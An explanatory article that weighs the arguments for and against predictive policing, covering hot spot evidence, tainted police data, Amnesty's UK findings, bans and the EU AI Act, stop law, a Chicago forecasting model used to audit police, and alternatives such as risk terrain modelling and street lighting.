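A burglar who sees a patrol car expects to get caught and puts off the break-in. He doesn't know when the car will be back, so he should stay somewhat cautious after it leaves. This is the reasoning for making many short stops rather than one long one.

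R Street says hot spot policing has one of the strongest evidence bases in criminology. In a randomised experiment by Sherman and Weisburd in Minneapolis, extra patrols reduced calls about crime. *Filaments of crime* reports that the benefit tends to spread to nearby streets, though it also cites research by Linning and Eck in which interventions that were too weak or too heavy backfired.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from patrols that followed maps of past crime. Fewer trials have tested patrols guided by forecasts, and R Street finds that the more rigorous ones have had more modest results.

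### 4. Patrols have to go somewhere

This premise supports an *argument from worse alternatives*. Millgate's commander has three cars to spare on Wednesday night whether or not she buys forecasting software. Without a forecast, she will send them where they went last week, where a sergeant has a hunch there will be trouble, or where residents complain most persistently. Like the sergeant in Ratcliffe's example, police relied on habit and prejudice long before they had computers.

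A fair test of a forecast compares it with the method it replaces. Millgate's example forecast raised many false alarms, but it correctly predicted eight times as many burglaries as random choice would have on average. Supporters think this gain matters most to understaffed forces, which have little patrol time to waste.

Random choice is an easy baseline to beat, but Brantingham and Mohler make the stronger claim that their software also beat the hot spot maps that police analysts drew during the Los Angeles and Kent trials. R Street calls this the most favourable finding for the product, and adds that several of the study's authors had a financial stake in PredPol.

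### 5. Anyone can inspect a written rule

Under the self-exciting formula, a square's score depends on the dates of its past crimes and a few fitted numbers. An auditor who has these can work out why Alder Street ranked sixth. She can also rerun the formula without the drug offences to see whether the street drops in the ranking, a test she couldn't perform on a sergeant's hunch.

R Street prefers *risk terrain modelling*, which is even easier to check. It scores places by features that tend to attract crime, such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings, so a resident can see which feature raised the score and argue about it.

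The premise is weaker for neural networks. An auditor could feed altered records into the convolutional LSTM and compare the outputs, but she could not use its weights to explain a forecast to a resident. Any inspection also requires a police force or vendor willing to hand over the rule and the data.

### 6. Police owe protection to people on dangerous streets

In 2020, a quarter of the violent crime on New York's street segments occurred on 858 of them, which averaged 16.5 violent crimes each. Weisburd and Zastrow published these figures amid calls to defund the police. They argued in response that many streets still had very high crime, although citywide crime had been falling for years, and that police and other city agencies needed to deal with it.

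The *argument from protection owed* is that residents of high-crime streets have the same claim to safety as anyone else, and that meeting it takes more police time where there is more danger. If a force keeps patrols away to spare residents the burden of policing, they bear the burden of crime instead, including the fear it causes. Patrick Green, who runs the Ben Kinsella Trust, an anti-knife-crime charity, says in the UK government's *Knife crime hotspots to see surge in police operations* that this fear shapes how young people move around and socialise in their own neighbourhoods.

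Supporters add that precise targeting can spare people on nearby streets the extra patrols. Even in the Bronx, most streets have little or no crime, and some of the worst streets adjoin quiet ones. Weisburd and Zastrow therefore call it misleading to label a whole neighbourhood a hot spot.

### The developers' answer to the feedback charge

None of the six premises addresses the objection that patrols create the records on which the next forecast depends. PredPol's developers reply that their systems used victims' reports of burglary and vehicle theft and left out arrests and drug offences.

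In Millgate, the cocaine offence would then have no effect on Alder Street's score. If the patrol also deters burglars, householders report fewer burglaries, the score falls and the cars go elsewhere. Any remaining feedback would move patrols away from streets they had made safer.

This answer applies only to forecasts built on crimes that victims report. A force that put drug offences into the same formula could not rely on it. Even for burglary, the answer assumes that patrols have little effect on how often victims call the police. How much of the crime in real records victims reported is an empirical question.

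### Britain's national crime map

On 15 August 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced a real-time, interactive crime map of England and Wales that would predict where knife crime was likely and detect early signs of anti-social behaviour. The UK government's *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike* set a deadline of April 2026 for prototypes and 2030 for a fully operational tool, with initial funding of £4 million. Kyle argued that police do their best work when they prevent crime rather than react to it.

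The planned data go well beyond victims' reports. They would come from police, councils and social services, and would include criminal records, the locations of earlier incidents and "behavioural patterns of known offenders". UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder in charge of the work, also wants to link health, education and online data, according to its *How can we use the power of data to make streets safer?*. One of the four initial projects UKRI commissioned, run by the research centre REPHRAIN, studies links between online harms and street crime. The developers' answer on feedback would need further argument to cover a map like this, because a person's criminal record depends partly on where police looked.

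The Home Office already has a simpler map. Its plan of 7 April 2026, *Protecting lives, building hope*, describes a tool that divides England and Wales into 1.46 million hexagons of about 0.1 square kilometres, each between four and five times the area of a Millgate square. All the knife crime that police recorded in the year to March 2025 fell in under 2.5% of the hexagons.

That figure is weaker evidence of clustering than it seems. Police record roughly 50,000 knife offences a year, so even if no two had fallen in the same hexagon, they would have occupied only about 3.4% of hexagons, and much of the country is farmland anyway. The counts for single hexagons are better evidence. Three in central Birmingham had 18 or 19 knife offences each, compared with a national average of about one for every 29 hexagons.

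In the plan, the UK government provisionally allocated £15 million over three years to improve the mapping, including with AI. A separate £26.25 million fund pays for enforcement and prevention in 27 police force areas that together account for 90% of knife crime. The Home Office has shared the hexagon map with those forces, and the money is to pay for more patrols, cameras, live facial recognition and knife arches (walk-through metal detectors). In Brixton, south London, the map highlighted two hexagons where phone robberies drove much of the problem. The response included more policing, youth workers and changes to sites where people hid knives.

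A week after the plan came out, UKRI announced a second phase for the predictive map, as part of a £50 million research programme. Science & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme* (2026) lists the offences it will cover: knife crime, violence against women and girls, theft, retail crime and anti-social behaviour. Local pilots, starting with knife crime, will aim for a 30% cut. The prototypes were due that month, but the announcement mentions no finished prototype and describes the map as still to be developed. UKRI's *Safer Streets mission* keeps the 2030 date.

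Keir Starmer's government, which made these plans, ended in 2026, but official policy still targets hot spots. On 2 November, the Home Office's *‘No Place for Knives’ campaign launches in London hotspots* (2026) announced advertising in Westminster and Croydon. As of late 2026, forces have a map of past knife offences, while the predictive version still appears to be in development. The government has not said whether that version will use a neural network.

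Police.AI, a separate project, is a new national centre for AI in policing. It opened on 10 June 2026 with £75 million over three years, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026). Its listed first-year work includes sorting digital evidence, analysing CCTV and transcribing calls, but not crime forecasting. It matters here mainly because of a planned public register of the AI tools police use, which would give each tool's purpose, risks and safeguards. The UK government expects every chief constable to complete the register, according to its *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), but officials are still deciding what forces must disclose and expect to allow the same exemptions as freedom of information law. A full register would strengthen the premise about inspection in Britain.

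### Where opponents disagree

Few opponents deny that crime clusters, but they dispute whether police records show where it does, especially for offences that officers discover themselves. They also doubt that a forecast predicts much beyond what a well-drawn pin map shows, and that the deterrence found in hot spot experiments carries over to forecast boxes that change every shift.

Others argue that a city need not choose between guiding patrols by forecast and guiding them by hunch, because it could spend the money for patrols on street lighting or youth work instead. They also question how open the forecasts are to inspection, since basic facts about the programmes in Los Angeles came out only after years of litigation over public records.

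The premise about protection is the most disputed, because opponents doubt that residents experience the extra patrols as protection. The Safety Not Surveillance coalition, a group of British digital, racial and migrant justice organisations, scheduled public meetings on "crime-predicting" tools in London, Manchester and Bristol for September and October 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance*. The government's own announcement of the crime map quotes Tracey Burley, head of the charity St Giles, who welcomes the technology only "if used with care" and warns that police could unfairly profile certain communities.

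## The case that forecasts repeat past policing

The opponents of predictive policing include civil rights lawyers, human rights groups and people who organise in heavily policed neighbourhoods. At its strongest, their case has five premises:

1. Police records show what police did as well as what offenders did.
2. Some of what police did was unlawful or discriminatory.
3. A model trained on those records sends officers back to the same places, and the choice looks neutral because a computer made it.
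4. The officers then make more stops and arrests there, which become data for the next forecast.
5. The people who live with the results never agreed to any of this.

Forecasts can repeat past policing even if no officer today is prejudiced. Suppose that for ten years a Millgate squad searched young men in the south of the district without good reason, and the force then disbanded it. The drug offences the squad found would still be in the data. Software trained on them would keep recommending patrols in the south, and a new commander who would never have approved of the squad could follow the map in good faith.

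### Tainted records in thirteen American jurisdictions

In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) looked for real cases of this in 13 American jurisdictions, ranging from New York and Chicago to Ferguson, Missouri. They chose places where the police were developing or using a forecasting system during the same period that a government investigation, court case or monitored settlement had identified corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. Richardson and colleagues treat the official findings as established, although a settlement involves no finding of guilt.

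In data mining, *dirty data* means missing or wrong entries. Richardson and colleagues extend the term to records produced by corrupt, biased or unlawful policing. Some of these records are fabricated. A former New York detective testified that his squad had invented drug charges against innocent people to meet arrest quotas. Other records reflect police targeting of particular groups. In New Orleans, federal investigators reported in 2011 that officers made unlawful stops and arrests, used excessive force disproportionately against Black residents, and targeted transgender people, sometimes with fabricated evidence. In Maricopa County, Arizona, a federal court found in 2013 that the sheriff's office had made unconstitutional and racially biased traffic stops of Latino drivers.

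Police misconduct can also leave crimes unrecorded. Some New York precinct commanders went to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints. The Justice Department wrote that the Maricopa County sheriff's conduct had made victims and witnesses less willing to report crime. If this mostly affected Latino residents, a model trained on reported burglaries would have sent too few patrols to their streets. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in a footnote but consider over-policing the far more serious civil rights problem.

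The researchers compared dates to connect the misconduct to the software. In nine of the 13 jurisdictions, police data from the period of misconduct was available to train or inform the forecasting system. In the other four, they could not tell. The study does not show that this data affected any forecasts, because the researchers did not obtain a system's training data, remove the suspect records and check whether the forecast changed. They say, correctly, that police and vendors disclose too little for outsiders to trace the connection, but the risk they describe is still inferred from overlapping dates. Because they picked places already known for misconduct, their result can't be used to estimate how common the problem is elsewhere.

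They describe three of the nine in detail, and the evidence for a link gets thinner as the systems get closer to place-based forecasting:

| Jurisdiction | Forecasting system | Evidence that tainted data went in |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Strategic Subject List, which scored people | Strong: the inputs included past arrests for drugs, weapons and violence |
| New Orleans | Palantir software, used largely to map gang ties and people at risk of violence | Fairly strong: officials' slides list police reports and the cards officers filled in after street encounters |
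| Maricopa County | Tools in four cities, including PredPol in Mesa | Weak: Mesa and the sheriff's office shared a data platform, but nobody has shown that the sheriff's records reached PredPol |

In Chicago, 56% of Black men under 30 had a score. According to city documents, the people the New Orleans system identified as victims and perpetrators of violent or gang crime were overwhelmingly young, Black and male. Officers had unlawfully targeted the same group. Richardson and colleagues think dirty data accounts for some of this match, but they accept that there could be other explanations. One possibility is that young Black men in the city were at greater risk of being shot. In discussing Maricopa County, they say there is no current evidence of dirty data in any of the four cities' systems.

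The study thoroughly documents unlawful policing, and it shows that arrest records from that period went into the scores for Chicago's list of people. The claim that tainted records skewed forecasts about places is still an inference, and it concerns older software, since the study does not identify any of the systems in the three cases as a neural network. To support the claim that patrols then distort the next forecast, the researchers cite a mathematical model by Ensign and colleagues. Critics often add a simulation that used drug records from Oakland, California.

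Richardson and colleagues' most practical finding is that none of the reform agreements restricted the use of data from the years of misconduct, although most of the jurisdictions changed how they collected and reviewed data. A judge could order a department to stop its unlawful searches while its software continued to train on records of them. The researchers want future agreements to restrict or prohibit the use of data from the years of misconduct, which seems a modest request.

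### Does it help to leave out drug offences?

PredPol's developers answer that they leave out drug offences and arrests and rely on victims' reports. Richardson and colleagues reply that officers use discretion over other crimes too. Between 2005 and 2012, the Los Angeles police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences. The error came to light in 2015, when the department was already working with PredPol, though there is no evidence that the faulty records went into the software. Such an error distorts a forecast map only if it is more common in some areas than in others, because downgrading the same share of assaults in every division would lower the totals without moving the hot spots.

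Victims and witnesses can be prejudiced as well. White Americans have called the police on Black people for holding a barbecue in a park, and in New York, quality-of-life complaints to the city's 311 line rose most in poorer communities of colour with the largest influx of white residents. This is a good objection to a model that uses every kind of call, but a much weaker one to a model that uses only burglaries and car thefts, where the caller usually has evidence of the crime, such as a broken lock or a missing car. Richardson and colleagues themselves cite a 2018 National Academies review to support the point that racial bias in calls for service is an open question.

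They also object to the choice of crimes. Surveys they cite suggest that white-collar crime has affected about 25% of American households and 49% of businesses, compared with a prevalence of 7.37% for property crime and 1.06% for violent crime. The surveys differ and use different definitions, so the comparison is rough. Patrols can't do much about fraud, so it makes sense for a patrol map to omit it. But people who see the map may think it shows where criminals are, when it covers only the few offences that police and vendors chose.

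### Amnesty's case against British forces

Amnesty International UK made a similar argument about Britain in its February 2025 report, *Automated Racism*. Amnesty surveyed which police forces had used prediction tools, compared the areas where forces used them with police figures on searches and use of force, and collected accounts from people who live there, including in a discussion group in Essex. At least 33 UK forces, almost three-quarters of the total, had used such tools, 32 of them for places and 11 for individuals. The place-based tools in the report include hot spot mapping and risk terrain modelling, and Amnesty does not describe any of them as a neural network in its published findings.

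One of the London cases involves risk terrain modelling, which R Street recommends because residents can check it. From September 2020 the method influenced policing in the northern parts of Lambeth and Southwark. Between December 2020 and October 2021, Lambeth had the second-highest number of stops and searches of any London borough, and 80% of them led to no further action. It also had the second-highest number of police uses of force. In Southwark, police used force at least 8,924 times between September 2020 and September 2021, 45% of them against people they recorded as Black. West Midlands Police has used mapping tools to predict knife crime since 2021 and serious violence since 2022, with money from the Home Office's hot spot programme.

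In all of these places, police stopped and searched Black people at a much higher rate than white people:

| Area | Period | Black people's stop-and-search rate as a multiple of white people's |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | year to March 2023 | 4.2 (24.5 against 5.9 per 1,000) |
| Lambeth | December 2020 to October 2021 | more than 4 |
| Southwark | year to March 2021 | 3.3 |
| West Midlands | 2024 | 4.5 (10.3 against 2.3 per 1,000) |
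| Essex | 2024 | almost 3, and up to 6 or 7 in some areas |

Amnesty International UK describes the West Midlands gap as almost five times, but its own figures give about four and a half.

The table doesn't support Amnesty's conclusion that the tools "supercharge racism". The four areas with forecasting tools have ratios close to the national one, and two are below it. The comparison is crude, because the years differ and Black people are more likely to live in cities, where police search everyone more often. Still, to show that software widened the gap, researchers would need search rates from the same streets before and after police adopted it, or from similar boroughs that never had it.

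The same figures support a better argument. Suppose a forecast doubles the number of searches in the West Midlands without changing the ratio. The rates would rise from 2.3 and 10.3 per 1,000 people to 4.6 and 20.6, and the gap would grow from 8 per 1,000 to 16. Nationally, 69% of searches lead to no further action. Even an unbiased map can therefore lead to more searches of innocent Black people, if police respond to it by sending out more officers who search the way they already do.

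Amnesty also reports that the West Midlands system "got it wrong" eight times out of ten. As with the false alarms in Baltimore, this figure means little without the size of the areas and the length of the time windows. An 80% error rate would be poor for predictions about a whole neighbourhood over a month, but remarkably good for one street on one night.

Amnesty International UK calls for a UK-wide ban on predictive policing, a public register of the systems in use and a clear way for people to challenge decisions based on them. It found no conclusive evidence that hot spot mapping in Essex affected crime. The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that forces have limited resources, that the public would expect them to concentrate on areas with the most reported crime, and that visible patrols in hot spots deter violence and anti-social behaviour. This is a reasonable defence of sending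 patrols to places where victims report robberies, but not of the Essex knife crime model, which, according to Amnesty, used data on people's associates, mental health and drug use.

### How accurate targeting could raise crime

Most of these criticisms depend on faulty records or unfair searches, but one from the law professor Bernard Harcourt would hold even if police records were perfect. In *Against Prediction* (2007), he argues that targeting the group with the higher crime rate can increase total crime if that group reacts less strongly to policing than others do.

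Suppose the south of Millgate has 60 crimes a month and the north has 40, and the commander divides 100 hours of spare patrol time equally between them. A forecast correctly ranks the south higher, so she moves 30 hours there from the north. In the south, ten extra hours prevent one crime. In the north, people are more sensitive to the presence of police, and every ten hours she removes lead to two more crimes. The change in total crime is

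hours moved × (crimes added per hour in the north − crimes prevented per hour in the south) = 30 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 3

Crimes drop to 57 in the south and rise to 46 in the north, so Millgate has 103 in total instead of 100. The south still has more crime, so the next forecast would again predict more crime there.

Such a difference is plausible because a man who steals to pay for heroin may take less notice of a patrol car than a student who steals for fun and has a university place to lose. Harcourt also describes a *ratchet*, in which the targeted group's share of arrests exceeds its share of offences. If an offender's chance of arrest is proportional to patrol hours, the south now has 55% of Millgate's crimes but 83% of its arrests, so arrest figures greatly overstate its share of crime.

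If the two response rates were swapped, the same move would cut crime by three, so a force can't tell from the crime map alone whether targeting will reduce crime or increase it. Harcourt was writing mainly about profiling groups of people, such as the drivers police choose to search. His argument is harder to apply to places, because an offender from the north can go to the south to steal. Hot spot experiments usually measure crime on the streets that gain patrols and the streets around them. They seldom measure it in distant neighbourhoods that lose patrols, where Harcourt's extra crimes would occur.

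### Consent, and the campaigns for bans

The best evidence that residents had no say comes from New Orleans. According to Richardson and colleagues, the city signed a free contract with Palantir in 2012 without the knowledge of key officials or the public, and cancelled it in 2018 after a backlash. By then Kentrell Hickerson, a convicted man, had gone to court to argue that prosecutors should have told his lawyers about the system's analysis of him.

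In Los Angeles, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group, used records requests and lawsuits to find out how the police department's data programmes worked. It wants the city to abolish the programmes and opposes reforming them, because it believes audits and cleaner data would only make the same policing look respectable. In 2019 the department's inspector general criticised the programmes, and the police decided to drop some of them. AI Now Institute's *LAPD to scrap some crime data programs after criticism* quotes Richardson on the episode as saying, "This shows a larger policing problem."

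Consent is a difficult standard, though. Nobody asks residents to approve ordinary patrols street by street, and people on dangerous streets never agreed to go without police either. The critics' objection to secrecy is stronger. A resident can complain about a sergeant's patrol plan at a public meeting, but only if she knows the plan exists. The 4Front Project, a youth organisation, told Amnesty International UK that officers had stopped some of its members and said they were "on a database", without saying which one.

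In Britain, the Safety Not Surveillance coalition and Amnesty campaign for a ban on predictive policing. The government instead supports predictive policing through its national crime map.

### What the bans cover

In June 2020, Santa Cruz, where PredPol had its first field test, became the first American city to ban predictive policing. Its ordinance covers software that predicts where crime will happen or who will commit it, so Millgate's map would be illegal there. The city council can make an exception if it finds that a technology has scientific support, protects civil rights and will not perpetuate bias. New Orleans and Oakland passed bans within a year.

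The European Union's ban is much narrower. Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act prohibits an AI system only if it assesses the risk that a particular person will commit a crime, based solely on profiling that person or assessing their personality traits. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that all of these conditions must be met. Police may still use software to support a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. The ban also doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for national security.

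Forecasts about places fall outside the ban. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* lists them under "Out of scope". The law firm Freshfields notes one exception, for location data that police use to profile a person. A map that ranks Alder Street sixth is therefore allowed, but a system that rated a man as a likely burglar just because he lived in Alder Street could be illegal.

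According to the Future of Privacy Forum, systems outside the ban count as "high-risk" and must meet other requirements, such as human oversight. That is right for tools that assess people, but the Act's list of high-risk police uses covers assessments of individuals and of evidence, so a forecast with no personal data seems to fall outside those requirements too. People who hear that Europe has banned predictive policing could easily get the wrong idea, since the ban does not cover the type of forecast that most police forces use.

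Regulators have been able to enforce the ban since 2 August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum reported that, as of early 2026, they had announced no action under any of the Act's prohibitions. The guidelines are not binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*, so a court could still read Article 5 differently. But in late 2026, a European force that wants to forecast burglaries by map square faces little legal risk under that article.

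### Can a forecast justify a stop?

The two officers in Alder Street stopped a man because he walked through a square that the software had flagged. In the United States, that could violate the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. Under *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), an officer needs *reasonable suspicion* to stop someone, which means specific facts that suggest the person is involved in a crime. The Supreme Court held in *Brown v. Texas* (1979) that being in a neighbourhood frequented by drug users is not enough. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), however, it allowed officers to count a high-crime area as one factor, and upheld the stop of a man who ran when he saw the police.

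A forecast gives negligible grounds for suspecting any particular passer-by, although it looks like a more precise version of "high-crime area" and a prosecutor could present it that way. In the example used earlier to explain accuracy scores, two of Millgate's 140 alerts in a week were correct. If 200 people walk through a flagged square during a shift, and one burglar is among them whenever the alert is correct, the chance that any given passer-by is the burglar is 1 in 14,000. For a randomly chosen square it would be 1 in 112,000, so the forecast makes the suspicion eight times stronger.

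Andrew Ferguson argued in *Predictive Policing and Reasonable Suspicion* (2012) that courts should treat a forecast somewhat like a tip from an informant, which officers have to back up with what they see themselves. A burglary forecast might add weight if an officer saw a man trying back doors at two in the morning. It should add nothing to a hunch that somebody is carrying cocaine, because the software made no prediction about drugs.

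In *United States v. Curry* (2020), federal appeals court judges discussed predictive policing, although the case involved no software forecast. Officers patrolling a part of Richmond, Virginia, where there had been several recent shootings heard gunfire, drove towards it and stopped a number of men walking nearby, without evidence against any particular one. They found a gun on Curry. The majority ruled the stop unlawful. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson, dissenting, warned that the ruling would seriously damage predictive policing, and Judge Stephanie Thacker responded that an algorithm is only as good as the data it receives. The Supreme Court has not yet decided how much weight a forecast should carry in justifying a stop. Such a decision may matter less than it seems to, because an officer sent to a street by a forecast can usually find another reason for a stop, such as a broken tail light,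 and then the forecast need never come up in court.

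## The case for using forecasts without sending more patrols

Some people would keep crime forecasts but change the response to them. They accept that records help to predict crime and that patrols based on forecasts can harm residents. Supporters and critics of predictive policing mostly assume that a forecast leads to a patrol, but when software ranks Alder Street sixth, the city could send a locksmith instead. It could also use the forecasts to check on the police.

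### A week ahead in Chicago

In 2022 Victor Rotaru, Yi Huang, Timmy Li, James Evans and Ishanu Chattopadhyay of the University of Chicago published a model that forecast crime in the city about a week ahead. They divided Chicago into tiles roughly 1,000 feet (300 metres) across, about four times the area of a Millgate square, and forecast whether each tile would have a crime on a given day. They made separate forecasts for violent crime (such as assault) and property crime (such as burglary). They left out drug offences because police may record those in a biased way. They trained the model on records from 2014 to 2016 and tested it on 2017.

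The model is not a standard neural network. Each tile has three streams of daily yes-or-no data: whether police recorded a violent crime, whether they recorded a property crime, and whether they made an arrest for either. For every pair of streams and every delay from 0 to 60 days, the software can learn a small machine that reads the history of one stream and estimates the chance of an event in the other. One machine might put the chance of a property crime in Alder Street at 15% a week after a theft near the station, and at 6% otherwise. With 2,205 tiles, the number of possible machines is

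(2,205 × 3)² × 61 ≈ 2.7 billion

About 62 million of these machines turned out to be useful. A second step weights them and combines their estimates. Rotaru and colleagues call the result a *Granger network*, after the economist Clive Granger, who proposed that one series influences another, in a weak sense, if the first helps to predict the second.

The Granger network first learns a curve for each pair of streams and then learns the weights, whereas a neural network such as the convolutional LSTM applies fixed curves to its inputs and learns all its weights together. The Granger network also does not assume that nearby crimes matter most, and some of its links spanned about six miles.

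The University of Chicago's *Algorithm predicts crime a week in advance* gave the model's accuracy as about 90%, and the Los Angeles Times' *Researchers use AI to predict crime, biased policing in major U.S. cities* (2022) repeated the figure. It means that, given a day with a crime and a day without one in the same tile, the model scores the day with the crime higher about 90% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. The model's precision, which is the share of its alerts that were right, was 43% for property crime and 46% for violent crime in Chicago.

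Two choices made the task easier. The researchers counted an alert as correct even if the crime came a day early or a day late, and they dropped tiles where crime occurred on fewer than 5% of days, probably about two-thirds of the city. In the remaining tiles, police recorded a violent crime on 7.7% of days, so random alerts would have been right roughly 21% of the time with the three-day window. The model was right about twice as often. This is a real improvement, but it isn't fair to compare the result with the precision below 8% that Albors Zumel and colleagues reported for Chicago.

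Rotaru and colleagues also ran their method on the Portland contest data and beat the best entry in 119 of 120 comparisons, although, unlike the contestants, they already had the results.

### What happens when crime rises in the model

The team then used the network to study the police. They raised the rate of violent or property crime in its input by up to 10% and looked at how many arrests it predicted for a week later. After a 10% rise, predicted arrests went up by 15% to 18% in some areas, mostly wealthy ones, and fell by about 36% in the rest of the city. Rotaru and colleagues concluded that when crime puts police under strain, they give priority to wealthier neighbourhoods and draw resources away from poorer ones.

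This result describes what a model learned from records, not the effect of an actual rise in crime in Chicago. The researchers acknowledge that they had no data on where officers were, and arrests can rise for reasons other than police deployment. Chicago's wealthiest areas, for example, include its main shopping districts, where a security guard may hold a thief until the police come. It is also hard to believe that a real police department's arrests would fall 36% after a 10% rise in crime.

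The team also looked for the same pattern in the raw data. Between February and the summer months of 2014 to 2017, crime rose by broadly similar percentages in rich and poor parts of Chicago. Arrests per crime, relative to the city average, rose in the rich parts and fell in the poor parts. This is better evidence than the simulation because it involves real arrests, but the mix of crimes, visitors and witnesses also changes between winter and summer, which could also explain the pattern.

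The evidence from the other seven cities is weaker still. The researchers had no arrest data there, so they could only observe that the model predicted fewer crimes after a simulated rise, especially in poorer areas. They suggest that police had moved away and recorded less crime, which is an odd explanation for burglary, since victims report it. An earlier version of the study, *Long-range Event-level Prediction and Response Simulation for Urban Crime and Global Terrorism* (2019), was more careful and called a shortage of police resources "a possible explanation".

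Phone data show more directly where officers go. Chen, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence*, tracked nearly 10,000 officers in 21 large American cities. Police spent 0.36% more time in a neighbourhood for each additional percentage point of Black residents, so a neighbourhood with 50 points more would get about 18% more police time. The disparity persisted after the researchers controlled for income and crime-driven demand. This is compatible with the Chicago result, because police could spend more time in a neighbourhood on average and still respond less when crime there rises. But it means arrests are a poor substitute for data on patrols.

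### Forecasts as audits of the police

Rotaru and colleagues wanted people to use the model to hold police to account. "You can turn it around and audit biases," Chattopadhyay told the Los Angeles Times. An auditor could feed a city's records into the model, simulate the same rise in crime everywhere and compare the predicted arrests in rich and poor areas. Repeating the test after a policy change could show whether the gap had narrowed. The data and code are public, so a residents' group with enough computing power could do this without police permission. *Watching the Watchers*, the team's essay on the study, presents this openness as a step towards putting AI in the hands of the public.

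The audit still depends on police records. Rotaru and colleagues doubted that cleaning the data could reliably remove its biases, which is one reason to be careful about how to respond to the forecasts. A later Chicago study, *How crime data incompleteness shapes ethnic disparities in predictive policing*, treats a forecast of a crime that doesn't appear in the records as a sign of potential over-policing, and a recorded crime that wasn't forecast as a sign of potential under-policing. It assigns these errors to ethnic groups according to their share of each neighbourhood's population. But if a victim never reported a burglary, this method would count a correct forecast of it as potential over-policing.

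The Chicago team also foresaw that someone could misread its findings as proof that poor neighbourhoods need more police, and send more patrols to people who already feel over-policed and under-protected. The team recommended allocating resources by need instead. According to the Los Angeles Times, this includes sending officials other than police to some calls. In *The promises and perils of crime prediction*, a comment on the study, Papachristos (2022) accepted that the model was more accurate but warned that misuse could make it do more harm than good.

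### What people in Chicago wanted to do with the evidence

Ziosi and Pruss (2024), in *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, interviewed 18 people, mostly from the Chicago area, about the model and the bias its developers reported. Seven worked for community organisations, six were researchers and five came from the public sector, including two police officers. They put the evidence to six different uses:

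| Use | What people wanted | Who mostly wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| Reform | Fairer patrol allocation, better training, more openness | Researchers, police and officials |
| Reaffirm | To defend current policing, or add police and technology | Police and other public sector workers |
| Reject | To keep such tools out of policing | People in every group had doubts; some in community organisations wanted no use at all |
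| Reveal | To collect data on police conduct | Researchers and community organisers |
| Reframe | To treat crime as a result of segregation and poverty | Community organisations |
| Repair | To invest in families and neighbourhoods | Community organisations |

One officer denied that there was any bias to correct: "We're there because the data says that's where we need to be." He wanted to try the tool, and he liked its public code because it could help the force look transparent. One of the developers did not want anyone to use it directly to allocate patrols. An academic researcher thought the exercise was unnecessary because nobody needed an algorithm to reach its conclusions about policing. A developer said the team had "no particular reason" for studying crime and had been looking for a problem with plenty of data.

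The sample is small, and only eight of the 18 interviewees had direct experience or knowledge of the algorithm. Ziosi and Pruss also oppose tools of this kind. So the interviews can't show how common any view is in Chicago, but they show that a police officer and a developer can draw opposite conclusions from the same result. No police department was using the algorithm when the interviews were published.

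### Forecasting from the street itself

*Risk terrain modelling*, which scores places by features such as bus stops and liquor stores, makes it easier to choose a response other than a patrol. An analyst tests which features tend to have more recorded crime nearby, and each one that passes gets a weight. In a common version, the score of a square is

relative risk = e^(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

where each x is 1 if the square is close to a feature and 0 if it isn't, and each β is that feature's weight. Suppose an empty building doubles the risk in Millgate and a liquor store triples it. A square near both scores six times as high as a square near neither, even if it has had no crime. The council then has two places to visit.

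Kansas City Police Department's *Violent Crime Reduction and Prevention with Risk-Based Policing in Kansas City, Missouri* (2021) describes a year-long programme that began in March 2019. At one junction with robberies and shootings, people sold drugs at a bus stop near a mobile phone shop. The transport authority removed the stop, and the fire marshal closed the shop for breaking building codes. Across 13 target areas, homicides, serious assaults and armed robberies fell from 696 to 531, or 24%. In four comparison areas, they went from 180 to 178. Arrests and citations from officers' own stops and checks fell by 58% in the target areas, so the data for any later forecast would include fewer incidents that officers discovered themselves.

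The gap between target and comparison areas probably overstates the effect. Violent crime fell by 9% across the whole city, so the comparison areas did unusually badly. Commanders also chose the target areas, and the Rutgers University centre that helped with the evaluation had promoted the method. The department told residents that its models contained no recorded crime. The features on the map are not crimes, but analysts normally need crime records to work out how much weight to give each one.

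### Street lights in Newark

In Newark, New Jersey, the power company PSE&G carried out the response. According to Results for America's *Reducing crime through street lighting improvements* (2026), the Newark Public Safety Collaborative, a partnership run from Rutgers, compared crime data with the positions of street lights and found the poles where the risk of violence at night was highest. PSE&G replaced 1,500 lights with brighter ones between 2019 and 2021, roughly in order of risk. The published descriptions suggest the analysis was closer to a hot spot map than to a full risk terrain model.

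Newark Public Safety Collaborative's *Can Enhanced LED Street Lighting Contribute to Reduce Nighttime Violent Crime?* reports that violent crimes at night within 200 feet of the new lights fell from 60 to 39, or 35%. Serious assaults there fell from 34 to 24 and robberies from 23 to 15. Violent crime at night did not fall around lights that the company had not replaced. The evaluation covered six months and found no increase in crime between 200 and 750 feet away, in the daytime or indoors.

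These are small numbers. If the underlying risk had not changed, a fall from 60 to 39 would happen about 2% of the time, and the fall in robberies about 13% of the time. The case study highlights that there were no homicides near the new lights, but judging by the counts, there were at most three beforehand. Because the riskiest places got lights first, some of the fall may also be a return to normal after a bad spell.

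A stronger test was the randomised trial of street lighting in New York's public housing, described in the University of Chicago Crime Lab's *The Impact of Street Lighting on Crime in New York City* (2017). Results for America's *Crime prevention through enhanced street lighting* reports that the lighting cut outdoor crime at night by at least 36%, after allowing for crime that moved nearby, and that the effect lasted three years. The trial is good evidence for lighting, but it did not test whether a forecast helps decide where to put the lights.

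### Would the police take the forecasts back?

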